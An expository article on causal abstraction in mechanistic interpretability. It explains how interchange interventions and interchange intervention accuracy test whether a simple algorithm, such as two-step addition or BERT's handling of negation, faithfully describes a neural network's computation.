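# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as tests of high-level summaries of neural networks

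## Networks, causal models and the idea of a tested summary

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a short, readable algorithm correctly describes what a neural network computes. A researcher writes the algorithm as a model with a few variables, pairs each variable with some part of the network, and alters that part while the network runs. If, over many trials, the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the researcher has grounds to call the algorithm a faithful summary. The usual alteration is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another. The framework belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal workings.

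Anyone with a copy of a neural network can inspect every number in it and repeat every multiplication. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that in this sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about the network. But people still lack an account of it that they can follow. Any such account has to leave out almost everything, and it is hard to know whether it left out something that mattered.

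### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a network that takes three whole numbers, X, Y and Z, and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two and then add the third, so a natural guess is that the network also computes P = X + Y and then P + Z.

That guess is a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for computing some of them from others. X, Y and Z are the inputs, P is an intermediate variable equal to X + Y, and the output is P + Z. For inputs 1, 3 and 5, P is 4 and the output is 9.

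This two-step formula becomes a causal model because it also defines what would happen if a variable were forced to take a particular value. Such an intervention replaces the variable's own rule with a fixed value and leaves all the other rules alone. If the inputs stay at 1, 3 and 5 but P is forced to be 9, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. X and Y are still 1 and 3, but they no longer affect the output. The plain formula X + Y + Z can't represent this intervention because it has no P to set.

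A neural network also fits the definition. Its variables are its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, and its rules are the arithmetic that produces them. The guess about P is the high-level model and the network is the low-level model. Because both are causal models, a researcher can intervene on each and see whether they respond alike.

### What correct outputs leave open

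Suppose the network adds perfectly. If its three inputs are single digits, a tester can try all 1,000 combinations but will learn nothing about P from the correct answers. A network that added Y and Z first would give the same answers, and so would a lookup table. The Stanford AI Lab post that walks through this example also starts with a network that does its task perfectly by an unknown method.

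Outside toy problems, nobody can test every input, so the difference between matching behaviour and matching computation matters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can behave identically on a test but use very different computations, and one of them may depend on shortcuts that break when the inputs change.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested BERT, an early transformer language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 90.8% on the standard test and 94.4% on new pairs of sentences that differed by one noun, such as "flowers" in place of "plants". But when the noun stood under a "not", accuracy fell to 2.2%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Negation reverses the inference, since holding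 flowers implies holding plants, but not holding plants implies not holding flowers. A score that far below chance means the model was answering almost exactly as if the "not" were missing. The standard dataset had hardly any examples that would have exposed this, and someone had to suspect a problem with negation before building a test that did.

### Inside a language model

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they change with the input. Training sets the weights, which are numbers that stay the same for every input.

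A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate list of activations for each one. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the main list for each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a sum. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

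Attention layers, which move information from one token's stream to another's, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately. The MLP layers contain the units most people call neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds some multiple of the result back to the stream. So if a language model receives the three numbers as separate tokens, no single position can hold P until an attention layer has brought X and Y together.

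The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons write their results to it than it has entries. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

### Quantities spread over many neurons

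Usually no single neuron holds P, but a small calculation shows how P can still be fully present in the network.

Each possible state of a layer with two activations is a point on a plane. A direction is an arrow in that plane, and the amount of something along a direction is a weighted sum of the two activations. Suppose the network stores P along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and Z along the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to it. With inputs 1, 3 and 5, P is 4 and Z is 5, and the two activations are −1.6 and 6.2. Neither activation equals 4 or 5, but 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 6.2 = 4 and −0.8 × (−1.6) + 0.6 × 6.2 = 5. The next layer computes weighted sums anyway, so it can use P as easily as if P had its own neuron.

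A real layer has thousands of activations, and it may encode a variable along more than one direction. Those directions define a subspace, which is the set of all points one can reach by combining them. For example, a plane through the origin is a subspace of three-dimensional space.

Little in training pushes features to line up with individual entries of the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream, and the weights that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual entries have no special standing. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for activations of this kind, though work on causal abstraction often uses it for any single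 activation.

Even in MLP layers, features often don't line up with the axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the architecture fixes the axes while training determines the features' directions, so the two need not match. The 2022 paper adds that they sometimes cannot match, because a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which the paper calls superposition. In one experiment, a small network was trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. These directions overlap, so an active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and the network can filter out some of the noise.

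This makes it hard to intervene, because overwriting one neuron may disturb several quantities at once without properly replacing any of them.

### Why finding a value is not enough

A probe is a standard tool for finding quantities that are spread over many neurons. It is a small classifier, trained separately, that predicts a value from a layer's activations. If a probe can predict P accurately from a layer, that layer contains information about P.

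However, a network may encode a value without using it. Geiger and colleagues show this in their 2021 paper with an adding network they built by hand. Its three hidden neurons compute X + Y, X + Y + Z, and Z. The output equals the second neuron, and the weights on the other two are zero. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the hidden neurons take the values 4, 9 and 5. A probe finds P, the sum X + Y, in the first neuron with perfect accuracy and Z in the third, which seems to strongly support the two-step model. But if the first neuron is set to 9, the high-level model predicts an output of 14, while the network's output stays at 9 because the first neuron has no effect on it.

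Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing a network to reading ripples after block letters are thrown into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They list three conditions that philosophers commonly set for a representation: the activity carries information about a thing, it influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can be wrong. Standard probes give evidence only for the first condition.

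BERT gives some evidence that such idle values also occur in networks that weren't built to demonstrate them. The 2020 study returned to the model after further training had taught it to handle "not", and tested whether it used an algorithm that works out how the two nouns are related and then reverses the answer when "not" is present. Probes could recover the relation between the nouns at 34 of the 36 places examined. At the most promising place, the study ran about seven million interventions, one for every pair of examples in the dataset, copying the activations from one example's run into the other's. BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts throughout a group of 98 of the 2,678 examples, and throughout smaller groups of 63, 47 and 37.

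Those numbers are small next to the probing results, but the comparison is harsh. Every swap within a group had to succeed, the authors tested only one location in full, and their quick search for groups could easily miss larger ones. They also calculate that random effects would almost never produce even one group larger than 20. The 2021 paper found the same contrast on a harder language task. Probes succeeded at nearly every location tested, even after correcting for what a probe can learn by itself, while interventions picked out only a few locations.

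### Where the idea came from, and the problem it meets

The theory of causal abstraction is older than its use on neural networks. It began with a general scientific question about when two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, answered that the two models should predict matching effects of interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, tightened this definition in stages because it could link models that differ in important ways. Geiger, Richardson and Potts applied interchange interventions to BERT in 2020 but acknowledged that their method had no formal grounding yet. The 2021 paper took that grounding from Beckers and Halpern. Later work extended the approach to large language models, as Asiaee (2026) traces in *Certified Interventional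 Fidelity*. According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), researchers now usually reduce the result to a single accuracy score.

Suppose a researcher reports that a language model "adds the numbers". Its answers are right and a probe finds P, but the model may have no step that adds anything. It may instead use many heuristics, simple rules that each respond to some pattern in the input and slightly favour some outputs. One might favour larger answers whenever X is above 5, and another might favour even answers when all three numbers are even. With enough of these rules, the right answer receives the most support overall.

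That does not automatically make the report false. A litre of gas contains something like 10²² molecules, none of which has a temperature, yet temperature is a good variable for predicting what happens when someone heats the gas. Rubenstein and colleagues give total cholesterol as a contrasting example. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but it is the sum of two kinds, one harmful and one protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so trials gave conflicting results. Beckers and Halpern make the general point that variables should not be merged into their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

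P is also a sum, so different pairs can give the same value. For example, 1 and 3 give 4, and so do 2 and 2. If the rest of the network behaves the same way whichever pair produced the 4, then P is a fair summary on those inputs, however many heuristics compute it. If a heuristic that responds to X alone also affects the answer by another route, P leaves out something that matters, and it may do so only for some ranges of numbers.

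## What it means for a causal model to abstract a network

The two-step model has a variable P and the network has only activations, so comparing them takes two translations. One maps states of the network to states of the high-level model, and the other maps interventions on the network to interventions on the high-level model. The high-level model abstracts the network when intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state gives the same high-level state as translating both the original state and the intervention, then intervening on the high-level model.

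### Two maps and one equation

One network that adds three inputs, X, Y and Z, has four hidden units: a = 2X + Y, b = Y, c = Z and d = X − Y. Its output is (a + b)/2 + c, so d has no effect. No single unit holds P = X + Y, but (a + b)/2 always equals it. When X = 1, Y = 3 and Z = 5, the hidden units take the values 5, 3, 5 and −2, and the output is 4 + 5 = 9.

Those numbers together form a solution of the model, which is a setting of all its variables that satisfies every rule. For a network, a solution is the complete record of one run. We write M for the network, M\* for the two-step model, and I for an intervention on the network. M_I is the network under that intervention, and Solve(M_I) is the resulting run. Feeding in an input also counts as an intervention, because it fixes the input variables.

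The map τ (tau) translates states. Here it keeps X, Y, Z and the output as they are, sets P to (a + b)/2, and discards c and d. The map ω (omega) translates interventions, so that forcing a and b to particular values becomes forcing P to half their sum. The condition is

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M\*_ω(I))

for every intervention I that ω covers.

Suppose the intervention I forces a to 12 and b to 6 while the inputs stay at 1, 3 and 5. On the left-hand side, the network outputs 9 + 5 = 14, and τ gives P = 9 with an output of 14. On the right-hand side, ω maps I to the intervention that forces P to 9, and the two-step model also outputs 9 + 5 = 14. The two models agree for any forced values of a and b, because both output (a + b)/2 + Z.

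The earlier hand-built network had a neuron that held X + Y but had no effect on the output. If τ takes P from that neuron, the network fails this check, because forcing a new value changes the causal model's output (the right-hand side) but not the network's (the left-hand side).

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition for models that involve chance, and called it exact transformation. The condition doesn't require ω to cover every possible intervention. If someone forces a to 12 and leaves b alone, half the sum of a and b is 7.5 when Y is 3 and 6.5 when Y is 1, so no single value of P corresponds to the intervention. A match therefore holds relative to some set of interventions, and enlarging the set can break it. Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve order. If one intervention on the network extends another, the translation of the larger intervention may not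 undo or contradict the translation of the smaller one. Without that rule, an untouched network could correspond to a high-level model in which someone had forced a variable.

### Ruling out accidental matches

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. Beckers and Halpern give an extreme case in which the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and only one situation arises. Then τ can map every state of one model to the single state the other is in, so any two models count as exact transformations of each other. In a less extreme case, both models have two binary variables. The first variable determines the second in one model, and the two are independent in the other. If ω pairs "set the first variable" with "set both variables to the same value", each model again counts as a transformation of the other.

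They address this by deriving ω from τ, so that nobody can pick a convenient pairing. They also require τ to map at least one network state to each high-level state, so that a summary can't include possibilities with no counterpart in the network.

Constructive abstraction adds a requirement about location. Each high-level variable gets its own set of low-level variables, the sets don't overlap, and each high-level variable's value depends only on its set. In the four-unit network, P has the set {a, b}, while c and d are left over. Once a researcher has chosen the sets and a rule for reading a value from each, both τ and ω follow. Only interventions that fix whole sets count.

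Geiger and colleagues chose this definition for their 2021 work on neural networks partly because it lets the high-level model have far fewer connections than the network. Every unit in one layer may feed into every unit in the next, but the high-level model needs an arrow only where one variable's value affects another's.

Researchers don't need to write the reading rules for intermediate variables by hand. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, describes how to get them by running both models on the same inputs. For each input, the researcher labels the activations in P's set with the value that P has in the high-level model. If two inputs produce the same activations in that set but call for different labels, the proposed abstraction is false.

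A network built from heuristics could easily have this problem. Suppose one unit holds X + Y when X is at most 5 and X + Y − 1 when X is above 5, and a second unit adds the missing 1 directly to the output. The network always adds correctly, but the first unit holds 8 both for 6 and 3, whose sum is 9, and for 4 and 4, whose sum is 8, so no rule can compute P from that unit alone. Adding the second unit, which holds the correction, to P's set fixes the summary, because the two units always total X + Y and the output depends only on that total. If several partial rules together produce a variable, its set must therefore include the units that implement each of them.

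### What a summary may leave out

*Causal Abstraction* proves that any assignment of this kind breaks down into three operations, each of which discards a different kind of detail: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

Marginalisation, or dropping variables, removes c and d from the four-unit network. The unit d can be removed without other changes because it has no effect. The unit c carries Z to the output, so removing it means linking Z to the output directly. The summary then no longer represents what would happen if c held something other than Z. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that marginalisation is exact for variables that affect no others and, in models without loops, for variables that are never intervened on.

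A unit's influence remains after the unit is dropped, though. If someone drops the correcting unit from the heuristic network, the output's rule has to include "plus 1 if X is above 5". The resulting model is no longer the two-step model, in which X affects the output only through P.

A variable merge turns a and b into one variable whose value is a pair, such as (5, 3). The summary can then no longer represent an intervention on a or b alone. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond to campaign advertisements in the same way. A model with only the three group totals can predict the advertisements' effects, but it cannot represent an intervention that makes the third voter vote yes.

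Most of the shortening comes from the value merge, which treats different values as one. The inputs 1 and 3 put (5, 3) into a and b, and the inputs 2 and 2 put in (6, 2), but both count as P = 4. With single-digit inputs, 100 combinations of X and Y shrink to 19 values of P. As before, the rest of the network must respond the same way to every pattern that counts as the same value. Rubenstein and colleagues work out the condition for averages. If many units feed many others through weighted sums, the average of the first group exactly predicts the average of the second as long as every unit in the first group has the same total weight on the second. If one unit has three times the total weight of another, raising the average by a given amount has different effects depending on which unit went up.

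A version of this requirement appears in the philosophy of causation. In an example from Stephen Yablo that Geiger and colleagues repeat, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson made it peck is misleading, because scarlet would have done the same. "Red" describes the cause better because it groups together the shades that have the same effect on the bird.

An example in *Causal Abstraction* shows how a value merge can look right but be wrong. The network outputs the larger of two positive numbers. One hidden unit holds the first number minus the second, or 0 if that is negative. Another holds the second minus the first, or 0 if that is negative. The third holds the sum of the two numbers, and the output is half the total of all three units. For 7 and 3, the units hold 4, 0 and 10, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues drop the third unit, merge the other two,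 and then reduce the merged pair to a single bit that records which number is larger. The resulting model identifies the larger number and outputs it.

That model agrees with the network on every ordinary input but can disagree with it when someone sets the bit. Suppose we run the network on 7 and 3 and overwrite the merged pair with 0 and 4, its values for the inputs 3 and 7. The bit now indicates that the second number is larger, so the model predicts an output of 3. The network outputs half of 0 + 4 + 10, which is 7, because it adds half the gap between the numbers to half their sum and never selects a number. If the merge keeps the size of the gap, which is 4 in both runs, the equation holds, and the model describes a different algorithm.

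### Variables that share neurons

Constructive abstraction assigns whole units to variables. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Parasite Features* that this may be too restrictive for neural networks. In the two-activation layer from the previous section, P lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and Z along (−0.8, 0.6), so each variable involves both activations and neither can be assigned a unit of its own.

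On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, that layer's activations are −1.6 and 6.2. On 4, 5 and 6, where P is 9, they are 0.6 and 10.8. Suppose the output is the sum of P and Z, and a researcher wants to replace P in the first run with its value from the second. The output should then be 9 + 5 = 14, but no choice of whole units to copy produces it. Copying only the first activation gives 8.56, copying only the second gives 15.44, and copying both gives 15, because that copies Z too.

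Changing the coordinates to the amounts along the two directions solves the problem. These amounts are 4 and 5 in the first run and 9 and 6 in the second. Replacing the 4 with 9 and keeping the 5 gives 14. The replacement adds 3 to one of the original activations and 4 to the other, making them 1.4 and 10.2.

Geiger and colleagues call such a change of description a bijective translation, meaning that every state in the old variables corresponds to exactly one state in the new ones, so no information is lost. The translated model's rules convert a state back to the old variables, apply the old rules, and convert the result forward again. Rotating a layer is the standard example. The theory also allows nonlinear changes of coordinates, because Geiger and colleagues did not want to assume that networks always store concepts along linear directions.

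Forcing P to 9 means writing 1.4 and 10.2 to the original network's layer when Z is 5, but 3.8 and 8.4 when Z is 2. An ordinary intervention, which the theory calls a hard intervention, can't do this because it always writes the same numbers. The version of *Causal Abstraction* published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025 therefore introduces a more general operation, the interventional, which takes the rules currently in force and returns new ones. In this case, it works out what the layer would have held, keeps the amount along the Z direction, and replaces the amount along the P direction with 9.

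Interventionals can change a model in any way, so the theory singles out families of them that behave like hard interventions. Such a family is called an intervention algebra and satisfies two laws. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and when two interventions target the same variable, only the later one has an effect. Replacing single digits of a number satisfies both laws. For example, setting the tens digit of 47 to 9 and the units digit to 2 gives 92 in either order. Flipping a binary variable violates the second law, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

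These laws make it reasonable to speak of P as a separate part of the layer even though it shares every neuron with Z. Geiger and colleagues prove that any bijective translation gives a family that satisfies these laws, and that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. A researcher can then look for a constructive abstraction in the new coordinates.

Some choices of coordinates hide a constructive abstraction. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, give an example with two binary variables, each standing for its own concept. They replace the first with a variable that is 1 when the two differ, and keep the second. Forcing the original first variable to 0 now means copying the second new variable into the first, rather than setting a variable to a fixed value. Reading the first concept also takes both new variables.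 The equation still holds, but the two concepts are no longer held in separate variables. Zaghw and colleagues prove that the only changes that preserve every constructive abstraction are those that re-express values within each variable's own set, possibly followed by a reordering. If P occupies a plane, any choice of axes within that plane will work, but the plane has to be the right one.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) say that the field has no unified formalism and no consensus on which definition of abstraction suits which situation. They propose a stricter definition, which requires every rule in the high-level model, not just the model's response to interventions, to correspond to some part of the low-level model.

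### Abstraction as an account of computation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the question of why a causal abstraction should count as explaining what a network computes to an old problem in philosophy, which is what makes it true that a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a particular algorithm. Early answers required only a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are so easy to find that almost anything would carry out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to each other.

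Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make that reply precise. For them, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm, written as a causal model, is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. They treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which identifies what makes a difference to a result and what would have happened otherwise. An algorithm that satisfies the definition provides such an explanation, because the definition requires every intervention on one of the algorithm's variables to have a counterpart in the system with the matching effect.

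Their main example is a task in which someone sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. In a hand-built network with 13 variables, grouping the neurons recovers a seven-variable version of this algorithm. In a network trained on the task, earlier work found no grouping of raw neurons that recovered the algorithm, but rotating one hidden layer revealed it.

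Whether a causal model abstracts a network depends on which translations the definition permits. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. The circuit also checks whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. A suitable translation still turns this circuit into the step-by-step algorithm.

The adding network with the idle neuron allows the same trick. Its three neurons hold X + Y, X + Y + Z and Z, and the second supplies the output. We can describe the first two neurons by the first one's value and the difference between them. On inputs 1, 3 and 5 these are 4 and 5, and the output is their sum, as in the two-step model. Forcing P to 9 while holding the difference at 5 means writing 9 into the first neuron and 14 into the second. The output is 14, as predicted, but only because the intervention wrote the new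 answer into the neuron that supplies it. No rotation of the three neurons would pass this test, but a slightly more flexible linear map does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that if any translation is allowed, a network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even the awkward cases as implementation, because the mapping gives full control over the system in the algorithm's terms. They think this minimal notion is useful, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, rather than understand one fixed table of inputs and outputs.

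If a child who can do the pairs task with shapes and faces has learned the general algorithm, the child should also be able to do it with arrows pointing up and down, once able to tell them apart. A contrived mapping fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this, because nothing in how the system works would make the mapping extend to arrows. Which translations to allow therefore depends partly on what the explanation is for, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right limits to differ between brains and networks, and from task to task.

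They see a similar trade-off in how a summary should treat mistakes. A network might follow the algorithm except on one mismatched pair, which it handles as if the two objects were the same. A summary that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but it implies that the network is doing what its algorithm prescribes. We can say that the network misjudged the pair only if we prefer the simpler summary, which is slightly wrong about the network.

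## How an interchange intervention works and how it is scored

Researchers can't check the abstraction equation for every possible intervention on a real network, and they rarely know in advance which activations correspond to "P = 6". An interchange intervention takes those activations from the network itself. The researcher picks a source input for which P is 6, runs the network on it, and copies the activations from P's part of the network into the same part during a run on the base input. The researcher then runs the high-level model on the base input with P set to 6 and compares the resulting prediction with the network's output.

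### One intervention on the adding network

The base input is (2, 3, 4) and the source input is (5, 1, 9). Without intervention, the network outputs 9 for the base input and 15 for the source input. A researcher suspects that a group of neurons, called the site, holds P = X + Y.

In the high-level model, P is 6 on the source input. Setting P to 6 in the base run, where Z is still 4, gives an output of 10. In the network, the researcher saves the site's activations from the source run, then writes them over the site's activations during the base run. The later layers then run as usual, and anything that doesn't depend on the site keeps its value from the base run. The intervention succeeds if the network outputs 10.

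Neither input has 10 as its own answer, so the network must have combined something from each. If the site stored Y + Z instead, the swap would bring in 1 + 9 = 10, the network would add the base input's X, and the output would be 12. If the site stored the whole sum, the output would be 15. If the later layers ignored the site, the output would stay at 9.

### Choosing pairs that can tell hypotheses apart

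Changing the last number of the source input from 9 to 7 makes the test much less useful for this purpose.

| What the site stores | Output with source (5, 1, 9) | Output with source (5, 1, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 10 | 10 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 10 |
| X alone | 12 | 12 |
| X + Y + Z | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |

With the second source, an output of 10 fits both X + Y and Y + Z. The two hypotheses predict the same output whenever X and Z change by the same amount between base and source, and here both rise by 3. The first source also has a limitation, because its result can't distinguish Y + Z from X alone. A researcher therefore needs to test many base-source pairs and check that the rival hypotheses predict different outputs for most of them. For single-digit inputs drawn at random, X + Y and Y + Z make the same prediction for only 6.7% of pairs.

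Random pairs are less likely to reveal a mistake if all the inputs have something in common. In the heuristic network from the previous section, the first unit falls 1 short of X + Y when X is above 5, and a second unit makes up the difference. Suppose a researcher pairs P with the first unit only. With base (2, 3, 4) and source (7, 1, 9), the swap brings in 7 instead of 8, and the network outputs 11 where the two-step model predicts 12. Over all single-digit inputs, 52% of swaps succeed. Swaps fail only when X is above 5 in one input and at most 5 in the other, so a researcher who happens to test inputs from only one of these ranges will see every swap succeed.

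### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is the share of swaps that succeed. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced it as interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For n pairs of a base input b and a source input s,

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

Here N(b, s) is the network's output on b with the site's activations replaced by those from s, and H(b, s) is the high-level model's output after the matching intervention. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all n pairs.

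The adding network has 1,000 possible inputs, which make a million ordered pairs of base and source. A computer can test them all. The number grows quickly when the high-level model has several intermediate variables, because each can take its value from a different source. For the task of comparing two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues use three shapes, which gives 81 inputs. There are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each of the algorithm's two intermediate variables. They ran the whole set on their hand-built network and found no disagreement. Language models have too many possible inputs for this, so researchers can test only a sample.

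In its general form, IIA is an expected value over a chosen probability distribution of interventions, so the score depends on that distribution as well as on the network. IIA also treats all errors alike. If the high-level model predicts 12, an output of 11 counts as a failure just as 0 does. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction allows other measures, such as the average distance between the network's output and the high-level model's. Other work uses the largest distance, which suits cases where a single bad failure matters.

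Interpreting a score also requires a chance level, the score a site would get if it had nothing to do with the variable. If the adding network doesn't use the site, its output stays at the base answer, which matches the prediction only when P is equal in both inputs, giving an IIA of 6.7%. A site that stores the whole sum would score 10%, because the network's output would match the prediction only when Z is the same in both inputs.

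The floor is much higher when there are few possible outputs. In a task with two equally common answers, an ignored site can easily score about 50%, so 60% there would be weak evidence. One remedy is to count only the swaps for which the high-level model predicts a changed answer, so that an ignored site scores zero.

### A summary that always passes

The trivial high-level model for addition has a single intermediate variable, S = X + Y + Z, and outputs S, so it has no internal structure beyond the final answer. If we pair S with the network's output, a swap replaces the base answer with the source answer, as the model predicts. With base (2, 3, 4) and source (5, 1, 9), the network and the model both give 15.

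The trivial model scores 100% on any network that adds correctly, whether the network adds in two steps, looks up the answer in a table or combines dozens of heuristics. If the network makes mistakes, the trivial model's IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy, because each swap reproduces the network's answer to the source input. Geiger and colleagues point out that IIA also equals ordinary accuracy when the base and source are the same input, since copying a value onto itself changes nothing.

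A perfect score is therefore informative only to the extent that the high-level model predicts something beyond correct answers. The two-step model does this at P's site, where it predicts a different output from the trivial model for the 90% of random pairs in which Z differs. If the network passes on those pairs, the site can't simply be holding the final answer. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, a network can also have perfect ordinary accuracy but imperfect IIA, in which case it solves the task in some way other than the proposed one.

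Some explanation methods consider only a network's input-output behaviour. LIME, for example, fits a readable model to a network's outputs on inputs close to a chosen one. It doesn't compare the readable model's internal structure with the network's, so two networks with the same behaviour get the same explanation, however different they are inside.

### The first experiments on BERT

The first interchange experiments predate IIA and used a stricter standard. In these experiments, from 2020, Geiger and colleagues tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differ by one noun, which stood under a "not" in 1,202 of the examples. Their high-level model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two nouns, which a "not" reverses.

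After further training on some of the sentences with "not", BERT got 90.0% right on other such sentences whose nouns it had not seen under a "not" during that training. The paper still treats this as weak evidence about BERT's internal workings, because nothing formally connects success on such a test with any particular internal structure.

Swaps could test the structure directly. Suppose the base example has "not holding plants" in its first sentence and "not holding flowers" in its second, while the source has "holding flowers" and then "holding plants". The correct label for both is entailment, meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. The nouns go from specific to general in the source and from general to specific in the base, where "not" reverses the relation. If the site held the noun relation, copying its contents from the source into the base should therefore change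 BERT's answer to neutral, the label used when the second sentence doesn't follow. If the site held BERT's final answer, or nothing that BERT uses, the answer would stay at entailment. Two examples without "not" couldn't separate the noun relation from the final answer, because the relation and the answer would match.

The paper joins two examples when swaps between them work in both directions. It then reports groups in which every pair is joined, called cliques, rather than an average over all swaps. The largest clique has 98 examples, so it passed all 9,506 swaps between different examples. A single failure would have meant dropping an example from the group. Unlike an average, a clique identifies particular inputs on which BERT matched the algorithm without exception.

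The 2021 study applied the same standard to longer sentences, built from a template with quantifiers such as "every" and "no" and optional adjectives, adverbs and negations. One example in the dataset pairs a sentence in which every baker happily eats some stale bread with one in which some angry baker does not eat some bread, and the correct label is contradiction. The high-level model computes the relations between matching words, combines them into relations between phrases, and continues until it reaches the relation between the full sentences.

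This model has 14 intermediate variables, and the researchers looked for each of them in 11 of BERT's layers. The 154 experiments took more than an hour each on average. BERT labelled 88.5% of the test examples correctly when its training also included labelled phrases, and 54.5% when it did not. The researchers calculated success rates using only swaps that should have changed the label, because swaps at a site that BERT ignores would otherwise count as successes whenever the label should stay the same.

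BERT followed parts of the proposed structure, while a simpler recurrent network tested for comparison showed none of it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes BERT as only partly representing the relations between matching phrases, and gives this as a reason to train the network to have the structure. During interchange intervention training, the network runs with swapped activations and learns to give the answer that the high-level model predicts. The paper's hypothesis was that a BERT trained this way to represent the relations fully would solve the task perfectly.

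### What a perfect score leaves untested

Constructive abstraction requires more than the success of every possible swap. Suppose a network stores P in one unit and outputs P + Z, except that raising P above 18 has no further effect on the output. Two single digits never add up to more than 18, so all million swaps succeed. But if someone sets P to 25 while Z is 4, the two-step model gives 29 and the network gives 22. A swap can't reveal this difference because no source input puts 25 in the unit.

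Lorenz and Tull made this limit exact in 2026 by defining interchange abstraction. It requires the two models to agree whenever any number of separate high-level variables take their values from source inputs, each possibly from a different one. They show that this is the same as constructive abstraction restricted to states built this way. Each variable's part of such a state must come from the network's run on some input, even if no single input produces the whole combination.

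The missing states hardly matter for a network that will only ever add single digits. They do matter if the network will also receive larger numbers, because P can then exceed 18 without an intervention. They also matter for activation steering, which means controlling a network by writing new activations into it. Geiger and colleagues describe activations that have the same value on every input. Swapping them between inputs does nothing, but writing in a different value might change the network's behaviour a good deal. In their view, an analysis without interchange interventions may show how to control a network's reasoning but will not reveal how the network reasons.

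IIA also compares only final outputs, whereas the full definition compares all the high-level variables. A high-level model can therefore contain invented parts, as Erik and co-authors explain on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. For example, we can add a variable Q = X × Y that affects nothing to the two-step model and pair it with d = X − Y, the idle unit in the four-unit network from the previous section. Swapping d in the network and Q in the model never changes either output, so the enlarged model still scores 100%. The full definition rejects the pairing because d doesn't determine Q. When X and Y are 3 and 1, d is 2 and Q is 3, but when they are 4 and 2, d is still 2 and Q is 8.

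Intervening on one variable at a time, as the early studies did, can miss errors in a high-level model when the network is redundant. Erik and co-authors describe a network that makes five copies of the same computation and outputs the majority result. Changing one copy never changes the output, because the other four still form a majority. They constructed an incorrect high-level model that gives the copies different roles and still passes every single-variable test. Swapping several copies together reveals the error, which is why later versions of the method allow several sources at once. In networks made of overlapping heuristics, a wrong summary could pass single-variable tests in much the same way.

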